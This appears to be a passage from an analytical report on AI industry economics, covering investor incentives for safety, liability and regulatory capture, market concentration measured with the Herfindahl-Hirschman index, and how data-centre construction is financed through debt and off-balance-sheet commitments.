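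A quarter may well be too high. Tallarita (2023) stresses in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* that index funds ignore climate costs that fall on people but not on large companies. An AI disaster could similarly kill many people or damage a democracy but lower share prices far less than the harm would suggest. A fund that holds shares across the market also holds shares in chip makers and cloud companies, which profit when developers build faster.

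The incentive weakens further when the harm comes later. Tallarita writes that most experts would discount future climate damage at 1% to 3% a year, compared with a stock market rate of at least 7%. If the harm of 2,000 came twenty years after the profits, it would count as about 1,350 at a rate of 2%. At 7% it would count as only about 520, which is less than the required 613, so even an owner who bore all of the harm would choose the fast plan.

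A fund that wants a developer to be cautious also needs the power to insist on it. Suppose the fund owns 5% of every other company but only 1% of the developer. It prefers the slow plan if other companies bear just over 6% of the harm, because it gains so little from the fast one, but it has at most 1% of the votes. At Anthropic, the founders have a majority on most matters, and at OpenAI a nonprofit appoints the board. Tallarita found a similar obstacle among the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad global share index. Of those outside the US, Canada and the UK, 94% had insiders who owned more than a fifth of the shares.

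Dharmapala and Khanna (2021), in *Controlling Externalities*, look at the wealth of whoever controls a company. A founder whose fortune is almost entirely in one AI developer has little financial reason to care about losses at other companies. Even where no one controls a company, fund managers may not pay attention. Gilje, Gormley and Levit (2018), in *Who's Paying Attention?*, find that overlapping ownership has increased far more than managers' incentive to consider how their choices affect other firms.

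Some evidence suggests that diversified owners do act differently. Condon reports that 360 institutional investors with $34 trillion in assets had joined a climate campaign by 2019, and that shareholders with concentrated holdings appeared less supportive of climate proposals. The equivalent for AI would be index funds voting for safety measures that cost a developer money, while shareholders with most of their wealth in that developer voted against them. If the funds supported only measures that also raised the developer's own profits, the theory would add little to the simpler explanation that shareholders want the developer to profit.

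### Liability, customers and reputation

Insurance could in principle make investors' calculations match society's. An insurer that covered all the harm would charge about 20 for the slow plan and 100 for the fast one, leaving investors with 79 and 23.5 respectively, the same as society.

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. In Trout's analysis, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid a bill of that size themselves in 2025, but it would probably have bankrupted many of the startups. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might have had to raise more money. Since its IPO, it looks much more able to pay, although a larger disaster could still exceed its means.

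Courts also have to connect the harm to the developer. If victims win only half of their cases, the damages in the example have to be at least 1,225 for investors to choose the slow plan.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, yet concludes that inability to pay for accidents isn't the industry's main problem. Trout thinks Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents, because the race for market share and the fear of falling behind matter more to them.

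Customers encourage some kinds of safety more than others. A chatbot that makes up facts is less useful, so a developer that fixes the problem can win business. In the example, investors would prefer the slowly built model only if customers paid about 125 for it instead of 100. Customers might pay that much for a model that made fewer everyday mistakes, but they have much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a rare disaster. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer wanted it to have "much more" priority when the survey's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that developers particularly neglect catastrophic risks.

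Even without courts, concern for reputation can give a developer reason to be careful, since a failure may destroy its future profits. If those profits are worth more than 613, its investors have reason to choose the slow plan. The risk of losing them should restrain a highly valued company more than a startup that expects to fail unless it gambles. But an accident also damages competitors' reputations. If it costs the industry 1,200 in future profits and three companies share the loss equally, the one responsible loses only 400, which is less than 613.

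The American nuclear industry faced this problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its companies realised that they depended on each other's conduct and set up a joint body to inspect their plants. Their shared insurer now also draws on that body's work when setting premiums. Trout considers this unusually effective self-regulation, but it came after a serious accident and was backed by a government agency that could revoke licences. AI developers have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is far from playing the same role.

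If customers, courts and concern for reputation restrain developers enough, developers should sometimes delay a profitable model because of a danger their customers would never notice. If developers fix the faults that lose them sales but leave rare dangers for later, that suggests customers are restraining them and courts and reputation are not.

### Regulatory capture

Governments could correct investors' incentives, but investors have an interest in what governments do. In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and get it. A government can pay subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back competing products and keep prices high. In return, the industry can offer politicians votes and money.

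Suppose a rule earns three companies $1 billion each and costs 300 million people $10 each. Each company could justify spending millions to get the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon fighting it. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for technical advice or hope to work for them later.

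A $50 million licence for large AI training runs would hardly affect Google but might put a small laboratory out of business, so investors in established developers could gain from such a rule even if those developers complained about it. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the September 2026 call for a slowdown warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Regulatory capture can also occur when an industry blocks a rule that the public needs.

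An established developer's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, since a sensible rule may suit it too. The evidence would be stronger if incumbents asked for a version that was harder on newcomers and officials then chose it over an equally protective alternative. Rules that incumbents fought and that cost them the most would count against the theory, as would exemptions for small developers. Lobbying records help establish who asked for what, but officials might have made the same choice without the lobbying.

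### Structural power

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described how businesses can influence governments without lobbying them. Companies decide where to invest, and governments need that investment for jobs, growth and tax revenue. If officials expect a rule to drive investment away, they may drop it before any company complains. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar dependence in AI, where governments regulate companies that they also rely on for their own operations and sometimes for investment and taxes.

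The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business influence depends on how much attention the public pays. Companies tend to get their way on technical subjects that few voters follow, and have a harder time once an issue becomes prominent. A frightening AI accident could therefore weaken the industry's influence even if the economy depended on the industry as much as before.

A senator might vote against a safety bill because an AI company paid for campaign advertisements. Another might take no money and vote the same way because a data centre employs thousands of constituents. Limits on political spending could change the first vote but not the second. To reduce the second kind of influence, called structural power, a government would need other sources of investment, or its own computing and expertise, so that it could act against the companies' wishes. The two kinds of influence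 can reinforce each other, as when a company pays lobbyists to remind officials how many jobs it provides.

A company's importance can also protect it after an accident. Trout warns that a government might rescue AI developers with favourable loans or contracts, or pay for emergency relief that the developers should have funded. Investors who expect such help have less to lose from failure, which makes the fast plan more attractive. Evidence from other industries gives only limited support for this worry. Trout finds that the government gave little lasting help to the companies behind the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and that the nuclear industry faced tougher regulation after Three Mile Island.

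If structural power matters in AI, governments that depend most on AI investment should regulate the industry most lightly, even where companies spend little on lobbying. The theory also predicts that officials will drop rules they otherwise wanted and cite lost investment as the reason. But a government may regulate lightly simply because it believes AI will benefit its citizens. The theory would be weaker if a heavily dependent government imposed costly rules and stood by them when companies threatened to leave. Heavy lobbying is milder evidence against it, since a company too important to upset would have less need to pay for influence.

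### Investors who want different rules

Both theories oversimplify if they treat investors as one group. A chip maker wants many customers, including foreign ones and people who run open-weight models on their own machines. A cloud company, which rents out computing power, could benefit from security standards that only large data centres can meet. A venture fund with stakes in small startups would prefer light rules and free models to build on. An established developer can afford to comply with rules that keep newcomers out.

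| Rule | Would probably gain | Would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for large training runs | Established developer | Venture fund that backs newcomers |
| Limits on open-weight models | Established developer | Chip maker, venture fund |
| Limits on chip exports | Cloud owner that buys chips at home | Chip maker |
| Strict security standards for data centres | Large cloud owner | Venture fund that backs small cloud companies |

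Some companies could both gain and lose from the same rule. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and might gain from a rule that shut out Anthropic's rivals, but it could also lose those rivals as data-centre customers. Diversified shareholders may also disagree with the companies they own. Condon describes 74 investors who filed proposals in 2018 asking 14 high-emitting companies to disclose their lobbying spending.

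These disagreements make the theories easier to test. When a chip maker and an established developer want opposite rules, capture theory predicts that officials will side with whichever does more for them politically, and structural power theory predicts that they will side with whichever provides investment they can't replace. Neither theory would easily explain a strict rule that both companies opposed.

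## Measurements of how concentrated the industry is

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40% of this market accounts for more than half of the index. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100.

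US competition authorities use the index to judge mergers. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. That threshold falls between the scores for five equal firms (2,000) and six (1,667). It is partly a matter of judgement, since the authorities set it at 1,800 in 1982, raised it in 2010 and have since returned it to 1,800. Above that level, they presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points, though a high score isn't illegal in itself. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares, so the index would rise by 400 if the firms with 20% and 10% merged.

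### Chips and computing power

Chip manufacturing is far above the threshold. The research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC earned 72.5% of the revenue from making chips for other companies in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The next two manufacturers, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9% and 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). TSMC contributes about 5,260 points to the index, and all its competitors together add fewer than 200. These figures include chips for phones and televisions, so TSMC's share of the most advanced AI processors is probably higher.

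Chip design is less concentrated than it used to look, because some of Nvidia's biggest customers now design their own chips. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute and relies largely on its own TPUs. If TPUs provide more than half of Google's compute, Nvidia's chips can provide at most seven-eighths of the world total, and chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei lower that maximum further.

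The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Google's share at about 25% and every other owner's lower, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index must be between about 1,150 and 1,750. The market therefore falls short of counting as highly concentrated, even though five companies own most of the compute.

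*AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, compares different chips by converting them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on their peak speed. Epoch works out who owns the chips from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. It cautions that its totals leave out chips smuggled into China and that some data centres it assigns to one company have several owners.

It also counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear among the owners. Both appear much larger in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025.

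| Developer | Compute used (million H100s) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceX's xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The index for these five is about 2,220, not much above the 2,000 that five equal firms would score. The order at the top is uncertain because outsiders don't know how much of Google's compute goes to its AI laboratory and how much to advertising, search and cloud customers.

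The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world had more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the five used less than 41% of the total. OpenAI used 28% of the five developers' compute but under 12% of the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) also concludes that most AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs. A developer that wanted more could therefore try to outbid other users for existing chips, as well as wait for TSMC to make new ones.

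### Funding

Money raised is a poor basis for market shares. Pejic reports that one developer, Anthropic, raised $107 billion in its IPO and the private share sale that went with it. That is more than three times the $33.9 billion that private investors put into the whole generative AI field two years earlier, in 2024, according to an estimate Marciniak cites. The first figure can't be treated as a share of the second, because they come from different years and money raised on a stock exchange isn't private investment.

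A ranking by outside funding would also put Google near the bottom, since it pays for its models from its own profits. Marciniak warns against treating venture capital as equivalent to corporate capital expenditure and research budgets. Adding Google's capital expenditure would correct the undercount but overstate what Google spends on its own models, because much of that money pays for computing that Google rents to other companies, including Anthropic.

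### What businesses spend on models

The most widely quoted market share in AI comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on how businesses use AI. Menlo reports that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on model APIs, which let a company's software send requests to a model. Menlo is a venture capital fund that has invested in Anthropic.

The table combines that figure with Menlo's previous estimates, including one from *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* by Tully, Das and colleagues (2025).

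| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Index for these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 2,049 |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770 |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,067 |

Smaller developers would add a little to each total. The mid-2025 survey covered just over 150 technical leaders and the latest covered nearly 400 business decision-makers, so the exact changes are uncertain. But if the figures are roughly right, concentration in this market rose sharply in little more than a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that it fell over a longer period, so the trend may have reversed.

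A survey by another investor, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, instead puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out that a16z, a venture capital firm, has invested in OpenAI. Each fund's survey therefore gives a majority of the market to a company the fund has invested in.

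That looks suspicious, but there are other possible explanations. The a16z survey covered 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and big companies may have stayed with OpenAI longer. The survey is also older, since the executives were still predicting how they would divide their 2026 spending. But Menlo's late-2025 estimate for OpenAI was 27%, so the survey date can't explain much of the gap.

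Payment records are better evidence of spending than surveys. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and handles invoices, can see which AI companies its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI business. These figures are much closer together than Menlo's shares, but they count customers rather than dollars, so a firm that buys one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions.

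Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers also overlap. Only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both companies (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8). That is about half of those that paid for AI.

Kharazian also finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. A random sample of 400 businesses would include only about four of these. Menlo may adjust for this, but a few unusual firms could badly distort the spending shares in any survey of this size. Most of the biggest spenders are venture-backed technology and finance companies, so part of Anthropic's market share may depend on investors' willingness to keep funding its customers.

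The developers' revenues fit Menlo's figures better than a16z's. Pejic gives $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic had 63% of their combined revenue. In Menlo's survey, it had 64% of spending on the two companies' APIs. The match is partly coincidence, because revenue also includes consumer subscriptions, which matter more to OpenAI. The companies have also counted revenue differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies as revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI counted only 20%.

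*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records instead of surveys. The records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud. On OpenRouter, the leader's share of tokens depended heavily on the month. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025, and Google's reached just over 40% by the middle of the year.

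OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its users are mostly app developers and startups, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating shares on OpenRouter as shares of the whole market. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which have stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. The study can't confirm or refute Menlo's 55%, but it is good evidence of how quickly customers move between models.

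### Where the market begins and ends

Figures for API spending leave out AI sold as part of another product. Pejic argues that Menlo's 9% understates Google's position because Google sells much of its business AI inside its Workspace office software and its cloud services. The same applies to Microsoft, which The Decoder describes as dominant in AI applications.

Suppose that AI in office software is worth as much as all API spending, and that Microsoft has 60% of it, Google 30% and small firms the rest. These numbers are invented, but they show how much measured concentration can change.

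| What counts as the market | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API spending only | 55% | 31% | 9% | 0% | 4,070 |
| API and office software, by seller | 27.5% | 15.5% | 19.5% | 30% | 2,280 |
| API and office software, by model developer | 27.5% | 45.5% | 19.5% | 0% | 3,210 |

The leader is Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI, depending on the definition. The last row assumes that all of Microsoft's office AI runs on OpenAI's models. The second row is the most useful for concerns about prices for office workers. The third row is more relevant to the risk of a hidden fault spreading through the economy, because a fault in OpenAI's models would also affect Microsoft's customers.

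Real surveys show the same effect. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked businesses which platform they mainly used to build agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Of the 162 that named one in August 2026, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. These figures don't contradict Menlo's ranking, because a business can build its agents on Google's platform and still pay Anthropic for the model.

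The size of the market is disputed. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists four figures for 2025 that the press has called "the AI market". They range from $37 billion, Menlo's figure for American business spending on generative AI, to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A company with $10 billion in sales would have 27% of the smallest market and 0.7% of the largest.

Consumer use is even harder to convert into market shares. Epoch puts OpenAI's users at around one billion, but Pejic thinks ChatGPT's lead is shrinking dramatically because Google can offer Gemini through search and on phones. Many people use more than one chatbot, often without paying, and some of Gemini's users may never have chosen it. Time spent would be a better measure than the number of users, though it would not distinguish trivial uses from important ones, such as asking about chest pain.

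### How many developers are near the top

Counting developers whose models are close to the best avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on sales. Demirer and colleagues tracked the top score on an index that combines eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. Starting in April 2024, Anthropic and Google briefly led, and the lead then changed more often and by smaller margins. By December 2025, several companies had models near the top.

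Entry has been much easier below the frontier. By December 2025, OpenRouter had offered models from 75 developers of open-weight models but only ten developers of closed ones, the same number as in April. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford figures cited by Marciniak.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) includes a July 2026 price comparison of leading models from five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Prices for a million tokens of output ranged from $4.25 for a Meta model to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. This roughly twelvefold difference would be hard to maintain if customers saw the developers as interchangeable. However, a cheap model may need several attempts at a task, and PitchBook warns that token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a finished task.

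Businesses also spend most of their money on an even smaller group. In Kharazian's October data, 69.5% of spending went to four families of top models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. There may be five or more developers near the frontier in tests, but only two that most big customers consider good enough for their hardest work.

### Changes of leader

Customers who have recently switched suppliers can more easily leave one that overcharges. In Menlo's surveys, OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, when Anthropic overtook it. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. xAI took the lead by winning over programmers with a single model, Grok Code Fast 1, released in late August.

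Individual models lose their lead even faster. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year. They had about 30% of use in September and about 60% in December.

This overstates the competition between companies, because developers often replace their own products. Demirer and colleagues find that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took users from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. As programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, the leading model changed three times, but Anthropic remained the leading company.

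Customers can switch models but don't usually divide their work among them. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. That might be enough to keep a leader under pressure, since a firm that has already tested an alternative can switch quickly.

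The leadership changes in 2026 look less dramatic. Anthropic extended its lead in Menlo's survey, and Google fell from a close third to a distant third. SpaceX's AI business gained 2.2 percentage points among Ramp's customers in October, and Kharazian expects it to turn the contest into a three-way race. That forecast is based largely on one good month, but the company has plenty of compute.

The concentration index misses all of this movement. If two companies with 55% and 31% swapped places every year, it would never change.

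### Open-weight models and falling prices

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Demirer and colleagues estimate that an open-weight model costs 87% less than a closed one with similar test scores, yet most users choose closed models. Users may value reliability, privacy or support, or the tests may not measure real differences in quality.

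Menlo reports that open-weight models' share of American business use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Their share of spending is smaller than their share of use because they are cheaper. The survey's average prices, as given by 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, were $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would be about 4% of spending.

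岳 also reports that Chinese developers receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi has 61%, DeepSeek 15% and Zhipu's GLM 11%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American one, has 7%. Open-weight models account for only 4% of American business spending on models, so the Chinese developers' share of the total is under 4%. These figures don't measure which developers lead in China itself.

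The index for open-weight models alone is above 4,100, about the same as for the API market as a whole. But Moonshot has much less power over Kimi's users than Anthropic has over Claude's, because many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter each had at least ten providers. If Moonshot raised its prices, customers could get existing Kimi models from another company, though they would still depend on Moonshot for the next one.

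Prices have fallen quickly. Demirer and colleagues find that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. In Kharazian's data, the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in one month in autumn 2026, though customers switching to cheaper models could account for some of that.

Closed developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Closed models on OpenRouter changed price in 0.9% of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Instead, developers usually release a better model at a similar price. Because customers then upgrade, the average price per token stayed fairly stable in 2025 even as any given level of ability became much cheaper.

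Falling prices don't prove that competition is strong. Better chips and software have made models cheaper to run, and even a monopolist would normally pass on some of that saving. Profit margins would be better evidence. If running costs fell by 90% and prices by only 50%, the developer would be keeping much of the saving.

### Rivalry and dependence

Two companies can have most of a market and still compete fiercely. Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86% of API spending in Menlo's figures, but many businesses already pay both and could move work from one to the other without opening a new account. Ten companies with 10% each would score only 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, yet they might compete less if each had customers who couldn't leave.

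Low concentration in one part of the supply chain also gives little protection if everyone depends on the same supplier in another. Suppose ten equal developers rented from different cloud companies, and every cloud company bought its chips from TSMC. The markets for models and cloud computing would both look competitive, but a fire at TSMC's most advanced factories could hold up all ten developers. The real industry is closer to this than it appears from the model figures. The five developers in Epoch's estimates use fairly similar amounts of compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and TSMC has nearly three-quarters of the contract chip manufacturing market.

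Market shares are also calculated as if companies were independent, even when one owns part of another. If Google, with 9% of API spending, bought all of Anthropic, with 55%, the index would rise by 990 points, nearly ten times the increase at which US authorities presume harm. Google's existing stake in Anthropic adds nothing to the index.

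## Company accounts and central-bank studies of how the building is financed

For most of the AI boom, the largest cloud companies paid for their data centres out of their own profits. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) explains that companies usually spend their own cash first, because outside money costs more, and borrow when that cash runs short. The largest cloud companies reached that point in 2026.

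Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds up capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together they spent about $97 billion in 2020. By 2025 the annual total had passed $400 billion, and it should roughly double in 2026, to over $800 billion. It would then exceed, for the first time, all the cash their businesses generate. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $41 billion.

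### Amazon's cash shortfall

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its staff, suppliers and taxes, but before buying buildings and equipment. Free cash flow is what remains after those purchases. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to use savings, sell something or borrow.

The first and last rows of this table use Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), a summary of Amazon's latest results. The middle rows use earlier results that Amazon (2026) published.

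| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29% in a year, but its purchases grew by 82%. The $42.4 billion is its cash shortfall over twelve months. Amazon was still profitable, with a net profit of $20.7 billion in the third quarter alone. A company can make a profit while running short of cash because, when it buys $5 billion of servers, it pays for them at once but subtracts the cost from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use them.

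Profits can also include money that a company hasn't received. Amazon reported a net profit of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, after counting a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion that came mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon can't spend that gain on chips unless it sells Anthropic shares or borrows against them.

D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that Amazon still plans capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, including some on robots and satellites. The same article reports that Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment topped $51 billion in the third quarter. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

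### Borrowing by the builders

On 19 November 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published *Hyperscalers' Financing of the AI Investment Boom*, which compares companies that build data centres with companies that make chips. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) lists the ten firms in the study as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Intel, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

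For every $100 of operating cash flow between late 2024 and mid-2026, the builders invested about $99, paid $14 to shareholders and added $2 to their cash holdings. They borrowed about $15 to cover the difference. Their net borrowing averaged $30.2 billion a quarter, up from $3.2 billion before ChatGPT. EconoTimes dates that earlier period from 2012 to 2018 but also says the data start in 2018, so the comparison is rough.

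"Investment" here must cover more than data centres, because it averaged $196 billion a quarter, while the five companies Van Nieuwerburgh studies spent about $100 billion a quarter on capital projects in 2025.

The builders paid shareholders about $27 billion a quarter in dividends and share buybacks, nearly as much as they borrowed. Until mid-2026, they could have avoided most of this borrowing by suspending those payouts. They had already cut them from 27% of operating cash flow to 14%, but chose to take on some debt rather than cut them further.

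Chip makers, by contrast, repaid slightly more than they borrowed and raised the share of operating cash flow they paid to shareholders from 28% to 34%. Some of what the builders borrow therefore becomes profit at companies like Nvidia, which can pass it on to shareholders while the builders still owe the debt.

As a group, the ten companies still look financially strong. Their debt fell from nearly 30% of their assets in 2023 to about 25% in early 2026, compared with about 34% at other listed American companies. But their assets include stakes in AI developers, so a rise in Anthropic's value lowers Amazon's ratio of debt to assets even if Amazon repays nothing. The study leaves out future lease payments and purchase commitments.

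The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 covers more of the industry's borrowing. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. These borrowers accounted for about 31% of the debt issued in 2026 by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt is outstanding, and says private loans make the total hard to measure.

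Estimates of new borrowing vary. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the $599 billion in its title and the Fed's figure are based on different definitions, and that the Fed excludes some private placements. It also gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the bonds that the five best-known builders (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle and Meta) issue in 2026. If that is right, these five account for well under half of the Fed's total. The rest comes from other technology companies, data-centre developers and companies that exist only to own a particular project.

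### Promises that don't count as debt

The Fed also counted off-balance-sheet commitments, or promises to pay that a company doesn't record as debt, at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The seven firms have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started. They have also made more than $2 trillion of other commitments. These are mainly guarantees of the future value of buildings or chips and "take-or-pay" contracts, in which a customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered.

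The same companies have around $800 billion of ordinary debt. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) says their debt had passed that figure by the middle of the year, but Lichtenberg quotes Fed governor Michael Barr as expecting it to do so before year-end.

The Fed warns against comparing the $3 trillion directly with debt, because the figure is a sum of future payments that haven't been discounted to today's value. For example, a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year counts as $15 billion under the Fed's method, but at an interest rate of 6% the payments are worth about $9.7 billion today. The company also gets the use of a building for those payments. Guarantees are counted at their maximum, although the company may never have to pay anything.

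Spread evenly over 15 years, $3 trillion would be $200 billion a year, or about a quarter of the operating cash flow of the builders in the St. Louis study. The two groups of companies aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that the industry as a whole could keep its promises if its existing businesses stayed healthy. It is less reassuring for any company whose promises are large relative to its own cash flow.

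The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion, which is close to the sum of the Fed's figures. The rating agency S&P counted about $675 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. That is well below the Fed's figure, but S&P may have looked at fewer companies or an earlier date.

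### How a separate company pays for a data centre

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of that, and the land, buildings and power supply cost the remaining $2.7 billion. A cloud company can use the buildings without borrowing the $2.7 billion itself through the following steps, in which all figures except the cost are invented.

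1. A developer sets up a new company, often called a special-purpose vehicle, whose only business is this data centre.
2. The cloud company signs a long lease but keeps the right to leave after five years. It also guarantees that the buildings will then be worth at least $1.8 billion, and promises to make up the difference if they aren't.
3. The new company shows the lease and the guarantee to lenders. They know that a rich tenant will be paying the rent, so they lend $2.2 billion. Infrastructure funds and other investors put in $0.5 billion as owners.
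4. The developer builds the data centre. Under American accounting rules, the lease generally doesn't appear on the cloud company's balance sheet until it can start using the building.
5. The cloud company pays rent. The new company uses it to pay interest and repay some of the loan, and any money left over goes to the owners.

Suppose demand for AI is lower than expected. After five years the new company still owes $2 billion, but the buildings are worth only $1.2 billion.

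| What the cloud company does | Cloud company's guarantee payment | Lenders' loss | Owners' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and pays rent | $0 | $0 | $0 so far |
| Leaves and honours the guarantee | $0.6 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Leaves but can't pay | $0 | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the cloud company stays, it bears the cost by renting space it may not need. If it leaves, the guarantee protects the lenders from most of their loss but doesn't protect the owners. The lenders can take the building but usually can't claim the developer's other property, because the new company is legally separate.

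A similar arrangement can pay for the chips, but chips lose value faster than buildings. In August 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, arranged a $2.6 billion loan through a subsidiary. The loan lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). If CoreWeave repaid the loan evenly, it would still owe about $1 billion after three years and would need customers for chips that were no longer new.

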